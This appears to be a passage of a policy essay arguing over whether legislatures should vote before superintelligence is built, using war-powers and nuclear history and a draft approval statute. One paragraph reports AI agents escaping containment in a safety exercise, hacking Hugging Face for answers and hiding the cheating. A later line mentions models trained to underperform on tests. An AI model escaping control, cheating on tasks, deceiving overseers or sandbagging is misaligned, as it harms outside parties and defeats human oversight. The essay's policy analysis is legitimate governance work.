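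Building superintelligence could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Patell and Guest also take preventive attack seriously, but they doubt that such dominance is possible and note that researchers disagree widely about how likely an attack is. If the risk is real, a legislature with the right to decide on war has a direct interest in the decision to build.

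### Companies, thresholds and copies

Most differences between building superintelligence and going to war are reasons to vote earlier on superintelligence than on war. Private ownership is the exception because it suggests a different kind of rule.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and space travel, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes their small role in advanced AI as a departure from that history. When a private company creates a danger, governments usually require a license from an expert agency, as they do for medicines, and Sanders and Casar propose something similar. Casar defended binding rules by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

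Licensing has the advantage that an agency can employ specialists, decide many cases and correct its rules when a product fails. But if the people who fear extinction are right, nobody could learn from the failure of a superintelligent system. A new department would also answer to the president, who might want the system built. These are good reasons for legislators to decide for themselves, though only on the rare system dangerous enough to warrant it. Building superintelligence would be more like going to war if the government built it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities.

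A national legislature also represents only its own voters. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that some researchers reject any development of superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Wars also kill foreigners who had no vote, but a system that escaped control could endanger people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it. A vote in Congress could so give only part of the consent these researchers want.

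Wars usually begin with a first strike that can be dated, though some, like Vietnam, escalate gradually. AI systems improve unevenly and may cross the threshold without anyone noticing when. The phrase "a broad range of domains" is as open to dispute as "hostilities". To catch systems earlier, Sanders and Casar would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This trigger is forward-looking, like the German court's test for deployments, but it also covers many more systems, perhaps including some that already exist.

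Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that year in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

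The agents did this harm during a test, before anyone had released them. Germany can exempt planning and preparation from its approval rule because staff work at a headquarters injures nobody, but testing an advanced AI system may do harm. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not cover a dangerous system that the developer kept for itself. O'Keefe's advance approval for testing is sensible for an agency's case-management software, but it would be a serious gap in a rule on superintelligence.

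A legislature can recall troops, but a model is harder to recall because anyone who has its weights can copy them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found that keeping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without the government's help. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but that would work only if officials could find every copy. Before the weights are released or stolen, the company could still delete the model, so a vote held then could achieve something close to a recall.

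### Nuclear weapons and the time to vote

An American president can order a nuclear launch without asking Congress. A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, so a president who wanted to respond before it landed would have only minutes to decide.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the U.S. Constitution cannot accommodate nuclear weapons. In Scarry's account, the Constitution requires Congress to declare a war and the population to agree to fight it. Scarry derives the second requirement from the right to bear arms, which in this reading spreads military power across the citizenry. A nuclear launch bypasses both forms of consent. Scarry concluded that countries must eliminate the weapons, since no procedure could restore consent in the time available.

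Few lawyers read the right to bear arms in this way, and a launch order still needs officers to carry it out. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military need not follow an illegal one. But a few officers trained to act within minutes are a much weaker check than an army that has to be persuaded to fight. O'Keefe similarly worries that officials could build government AI systems that always obey, whereas soldiers and civil servants can resist unlawful orders.

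Members of Congress have tried to regain some control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2016 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey, introduced a bill that would bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. They have reintroduced it since, but it has not become law. The bill would still let the president retaliate without a vote, on the reasoning that the need for speed justifies skipping one only after an enemy has fired. A president who strikes first usually has more choice about when. Opponents answer that a public debate would warn the enemy, and that allies depend on the threat of American first use. A 2019 bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith would have ruled out first use altogether. Legislators who worry about superintelligence face the same choice between requiring a vote and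 imposing a ban.

AI could also make first strikes harder to define. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill on consulting Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no service members and end within hours.

The need for speed ruled out a vote on launching nuclear weapons, but it does not explain why Congress had so little say in building them. The atomic bomb took years to develop, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead without a vote of Congress, although officials had discussed it for months. Training an AI model takes weeks or months, and building data centers takes longer. The argument that there is no time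 to vote therefore suits a launch order, while the decision to build superintelligence looks more like Truman's in 1950. If legislators do not vote before the system is built, it might act too fast for any later vote to matter.

### The objection that rivals will not wait

The strongest argument against a vote is that a country that refuses to build superintelligence can still be affected by it. When the House of Commons rejected strikes on Syria in 2013, Britain stayed out of the operation. If Congress refused superintelligence and China built it, Americans would live with the consequences without controlling the system. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Even if no rival took advantage, a country that refused would lose benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called the proposed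 ban "a profound mistake" that would hold back medical breakthroughs and productivity.

This argument counts mainly against refusing permission, and much less against holding a vote. A vote takes days or weeks, and legislators who find the argument convincing can vote yes. But legislatures often avoid difficult votes, as Congress did over Obama's 2015 request to authorize force against the Islamic State group. Under a rule that forbids building until Congress approves, an American project would be stopped for as long as Congress avoided the vote, while rivals carried on.

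Winning the race might also bring less safety than supporters of racing expect. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state, while one that kept control would invite sabotage. An open vote might make sabotage easier by revealing to rivals when a project was about to begin, so this reply doesn't entirely support voting.

Rivals might also agree to wait. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The findings of the data center bill quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporting a pause or slowdown if others did the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft text and says it would be technically sufficient if countries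 adopted it at once. But it also says that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

A legislative vote could make an American promise in such an agreement more believable. Patell and Guest explain that promises persuade rivals when breaking them would harm whoever made them, and a president who must first win a public vote cannot quietly change course. They also warn that the gains from dominance might outweigh any political damage, and that leaders who intend restraint now may want something else once they have the power. China's legislature could not offer the same assurance, because it does not act independently of the leadership, so Washington would need inspections. The objection from rivals is strong against a permanent ban by one country, but weaker against a rule that lets legislators approve a project if others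 refuse to stop.

### Whether legislators could judge

O'Keefe takes seriously the complaint that Congress is unpopular, polarized and often deadlocked, and that giving it more responsibility for complex technology may be unwise. Its record on war supports the complaint, since most senators apparently did not read the full intelligence estimate before voting on Iraq in 2002.

O'Keefe would give Congress its own research office, modeled partly on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Each party would have its own experts, with protected funding for the minority. These experts would question tests run by others and try out prototypes in secure facilities. O'Keefe also notes that early Congresses decided military details down to the number of troops and their rations. But he concedes that such resources are "unlikely to wake Congress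 from its current slumber". They would do little for members who voted with their party regardless, though they would help those who wanted to understand a system.

The executive's record is not much better, as its handling of intelligence on the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq showed. The question is also only partly technical, since experts can estimate how likely a disaster is but have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear for the sake of new medicines.

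Legislators would still need a rough idea of the risk, and congressional staff could not settle what the experts dispute. The data center bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", while the 2023 New Republic essay cites an *Economist* survey in which many experts saw no risk of calamity. Legislators considering a war can question generals who have fought one, but nobody has experience with superintelligence, so an agency deciding on a license would have to guess too. With so little evidence, legislators might fail to agree on anything, and the outcome would then depend on whether the law allowed building to continue in the meantime.

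## A draft approval rule for superintelligence, tested against the record

Specific wording makes it easier to see where a rule on superintelligence would fail. The statute below is only an illustration, which no legislator has proposed, and its dollar figure is arbitrary.

> No person may train or deploy an AI system above the threshold unless an Act of Congress has approved that project. A system is above the threshold if the computing power for its training run cost more than $1 billion.

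Cost is a crude substitute for capability, but accountants can check it, and nobody can be sure before training whether a run will produce superintelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), sets a similar threshold of $100 million of computing power. The draft requires consent beforehand, as the German rule does, so nobody may build if Congress does nothing. A determined developer or president could still get around it in ways that are easy to predict from the history of war powers.

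### Trigger: split runs and research models

A developer planning a $1.2 billion run could stay under the threshold by dividing it into three $400 million runs, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. This applies the argument from intermittent hostilities to computing power. The draft could address this by counting everything that went into a system, including earlier runs whose weights or output it uses.

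The drawback is that such a total never falls. Ordinary chatbots also descend from earlier models, so after enough updates each would cross the threshold, and Congress would have to vote on products that nobody fears. Congress could let an agency grant exemptions, but then the executive would again decide what the trigger covers.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. ControlAI cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that GPT-2, one of the company's early models, may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. If costs fell by the same factor again, a system that takes $1 billion to train today would take less than $2 million. A dollar threshold therefore needs a second test based on what the system can do. Sanders and Casar's ban has useful wording for this test because it covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified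 to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. A developer could not avoid the rule by leaving out an easy final step, though people would argue about what counts as easy.

Developers would also ask for a research exemption, and some research deserves one. But a company could then call its largest model an experiment, much as Gerhard Schröder's government called the AWACS flights routine. O'Keefe, who would exempt testing and development of government systems, sees this danger but considers the definition "a manageable legislative drafting task". Given fifty years of argument over "hostilities", it would probably be harder than that. An exemption based on size would be safer than one based on purpose. Small runs would be exempt, and large ones would need a vote whatever their label. The drawback is that safety researchers who need to study the most powerful systems would also have to ask Congress.

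### Timing: a request after the data center is built

The draft rule requires a vote before training starts. But by then the developer may have built the data center and bought the chips, so refusing would be as awkward as it was for the British MPs who voted on Iraq when troops were already deployed.

Congress could require developers to apply before they build or expand a site for a project above the threshold. A company could get around this by saying that the site was for its existing customers and changing its mind later. A company that already owned enough computing power would not need to build, so it would not have to apply. Legislators would also be voting on a plan, because there would be no model to test yet. Generals can describe an operation fairly well before it starts, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

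Congress could vote twice, which would reduce the conflict between voting early and voting with enough information. A first Act would permit construction and training up to a fixed point, and a second, after tests, would permit the rest. The first Act could also state that spending money on the project gives a developer no claim to approval or compensation. Lenders would probably charge more for such a project, which is partly the purpose, because those who chose to build early would bear more of the cost of a refusal.

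If a developer claimed that a rival was close to finishing, Congress could guarantee a vote within ten days of a complete application, instead of allowing an emergency exception like Germany's. That would answer the objection that legislatures are slow, but members might have to accept a claim about a foreign project that they had no time to check, as senators did after the Gulf of Tonkin.

### Information: results the developer chose

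The draft doesn't require a developer to tell Congress anything, so an applicant could leave out its failed tests, as the Johnson administration left out the *Maddox* cable.

A recent inquiry shows how much a cooperative company may hold back. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to information including data on training, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate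 other AI developers".

That is a legitimate reason, and the arrangement was more honest than the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew what kind of material was missing, but they still had to take the conclusions largely on trust, which would be a poor basis for a vote. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

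A better draft would require the developer to send the full test results and any written objections from its engineers to a secure facility run by Congress, where cleared technical staff could read them. Everyone else would receive a redacted version with a list of what was missing. If the developer had withheld something important, the approval would be void.

Some of the drawbacks are predictable. Keeping several companies' secrets in one building would attract foreign spies. Engineers might stop writing down their doubts if they knew Congress would read them. Full access would not guarantee a clear answer either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

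### Vote: approval inside a larger bill

Supporters of a project would have little reason to risk a separate vote on it. They could add one sentence of approval to the annual defense act or to a bill that keeps the government open, and members would then have to accept the project or vote against paying the troops. Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had consented to the Kosovo war by passing a spending act, and German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the Afghanistan mandate to a vote of confidence in his government.

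The draft could require each approval to be a standalone measure that names the project and passes by a recorded vote in each chamber. It could also state that spending money on a project never counts as approving it. But Clinton's lawyers got around a similar clause over Kosovo, and O'Keefe concedes that his plan could not bind a later Congress to any particular form of approval.

House and Senate rules would offer better protection. The Senate already needs 60 votes to waive some of its budget rules, and it could set the same threshold for waiving a rule against attaching the approval to another bill. In the House, a majority can usually waive such rules, so the leadership could still combine the two if enough members agreed.

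A separate bill would also be open to a filibuster, so 41 senators could block a project that most of the country wanted. Congress could exempt approvals from the filibuster, as it does for resolutions to end a war, but a bare majority could then approve a project this dangerous without meeting any of the minority's conditions. The number of senators who should be able to block approval depends partly on how much public support counts as "strong public buy-in", which the Statement on Superintelligence does not specify.

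### Scope: successor models and expiry dates

The weak word in the draft is "project", which a developer could stretch to cover successor models, just as government lawyers stretched the 2001 authorization to cover "associated forces".

An approval could instead cover a single model and list the changes its developer may make. O'Keefe suggests allowing changes that maintain a system, improve its interface or strengthen its security, while forbidding riskier new uses, and letting Congress widen the deployment as it gains confidence. This would work well for government software, but changes to the most advanced models are harder to classify, and legislators might not know which ones matter. For example, a developer that trained its model to find its own security flaws could call this a security improvement, although it would also make the model better at hacking.

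An end date would limit what a developer could do through gradual changes, but only if it came soon enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The best public models reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the pace holds, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6):

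| Length of the permission | Growth in task length | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.07 times | 29 hours |
| 60 days, as in the War Powers Resolution | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months, as in most German mandates | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 24 months, the life of one Congress | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

Under a 12-month permission, legislators could approve a system that handles a little over three days of skilled work and not vote again until its successors handle nearly seven weeks. Small extensions would matter more than they did in war. Two extra months, like those the German government sought for Afghanistan in 2008, would raise the growth between votes from 10 times to about 15 times. The first row is more reassuring, since a developer would lose very little progress if the legislature voted within ten days.

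Congress could also set the length of a permission by the growth it was willing to accept. A permission for one doubling would last 3.6 months, and one for a threefold increase would last 5.7 months.

These numbers are less certain than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would still put a year's growth anywhere between 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals more than four months of progress at the current pace.

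Equal multiples of time horizon may not mean equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026) estimated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. No one knows what time horizon would amount to superintelligence, which involves far more than the software tasks that make up most of these tests.

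Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, he calculates that benchmark-based estimates overstate the length of task AI completes 80% of the time inside the two companies by factors of 33 and 41. That length also grew much more slowly on OpenAI's real work between June and October than the estimates implied. If he is right, a 12-month permission would be less dangerous than the table suggests. But the 3.6-month figure comes from public models, and companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

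If Congress assumes too fast a pace, it holds some unnecessary votes, but if it assumes too slow a pace, the system may outgrow its permission before the next vote. The second mistake is worse, which favors permissions of about four months. But permissions that short mean three votes a year on each project, and the German renewals show how quickly frequent votes become routine.

A better permission would end on its expiry date or when the system reached, say, twice the time horizon that Congress had examined, whichever came first. A limit set as a multiple would be more reliable than one set in hours, because an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion cancels out. But the same independent testers would have to measure both horizons, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

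### Enforcement against a company

Governments can stop a company much faster than Congress can stop a president. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026). The administration had barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline within days of unveiling them (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Two weeks later the government let a small group of customers use Mythos 5 again. At the administration's request, OpenAI offered its own new model only to customers officials had approved.

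A company depends on suppliers, banks and customers who fear the law, and it cannot claim constitutional powers of its own, as the president did over Iran. But these orders restricted who could use finished models. The draft would also have to stop training, which a company can do without a single outside customer, so its main targets would be the things that training needs:

| What Congress could cut off | How | Weakness |
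|---|---|---|
| Chips | Forbid sales, repairs and cloud rental to a developer without approval | Chips already delivered keep running |
| Power | Require the utility to disconnect the site | Other users of the site lose service; some sites have their own generators |
| Money | Forbid loans, investment and payments for the system | Slow if the company has cash in reserve |

Congress has already tried to enforce a law through suppliers. *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* explains that a law that took effect on 19 January 2025 made it illegal for American firms to distribute, maintain or update the video app TikTok unless it left Chinese control. The fine was $5,000 per American user, or about $850 billion for 170 million users. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, reports that Apple and Google removed the app from their stores the day the law took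 effect, while Oracle and Akamai shut off its servers. TikTok was unavailable for about 12 hours.

Oracle and Akamai restored TikTok that evening, apparently because Donald Trump's team had informally assured them that he would protect them. After taking office the next day, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Apple and Google brought the app back in February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi promised in writing not to pursue them. By June, Trump had announced a third reprieve. Congress had passed the law by 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously. The companies went ahead because they did not expect to pay, so a larger fine would probably have made little difference. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would come to $1.2 billion over 60 days, which is small compared with the cost of the largest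 data centers.

The shutdown power in that bill would also belong to the executive. The secretary of homeland security would decide when to use it, after consulting two other senior officials. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes how much control the administration already had over new models by July. A government with that much control could stop a company that Congress had approved or protect one that lacked approval.

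A stronger draft would let others sue besides a chamber of Congress, whose majority might support the president. A rival developer that had obeyed the rule and lost business would have a concrete injury, although companies might then use the courts to delay one another. Employees would often be the first to know of a violation, and some might be willing to come forward, since several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. It would be a natural model, except that the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss such suits. Removing that power would invite the objection that Congress had taken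 law enforcement away from the president.

Trump's lawyers have made a broader argument that a president could use for superintelligence. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein 2025) quotes letters in which Bondi told companies that the TikTok law was "properly read not to infringe upon" the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. Rozenshtein answers that Congress has its own power over foreign commerce, and that the law was too clear to contain an unwritten exception. His answer is persuasive, but the president's claim would be more plausible for a technology with obvious military uses than for a video app. The draft should therefore rule out any waiver on national security grounds. It should also let courts halt work while they hear a case, because a fine from the next administration would come too late.

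### A secret government project

The draft might not cover the government, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government unless the text shows otherwise. The drafters would therefore have to name federal agencies and their contractors.

Naming them would not make the rule easy to enforce. Chip suppliers and utilities would work under classified contracts, possibly without knowing what the site was for, and the Justice Department would not prosecute its own government's project. Rivals could not sue over a project they did not know about. Most members of Congress might fund the project unknowingly, as they did the atomic bomb.

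Control over spending is the best remaining check. Congress could forbid any spending, including from classified budgets, on a system above the threshold without an Act approving it. O'Keefe would make federal employees and vendors who willfully broke his rule personally liable to civil and criminal penalties, as in the law against spending money that Congress has not provided. The penalties might make officials hesitate even if the president did not. But a president can pardon federal crimes, and a contractor with a written promise from the attorney general might feel as safe as Apple and Google did.

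Congress could approve a secret project through a public Act with a classified annex. The Act would state the project's existence, its limits and its end date, and the annex would describe the system. The Act would still reveal the project to rivals, and a president might cite that as a reason not to seek approval. If the president didn't seek approval, legislators would learn of the project only if an official or contractor told them, so the draft would need to protect anyone who took classified evidence of an unapproved project to Congress.
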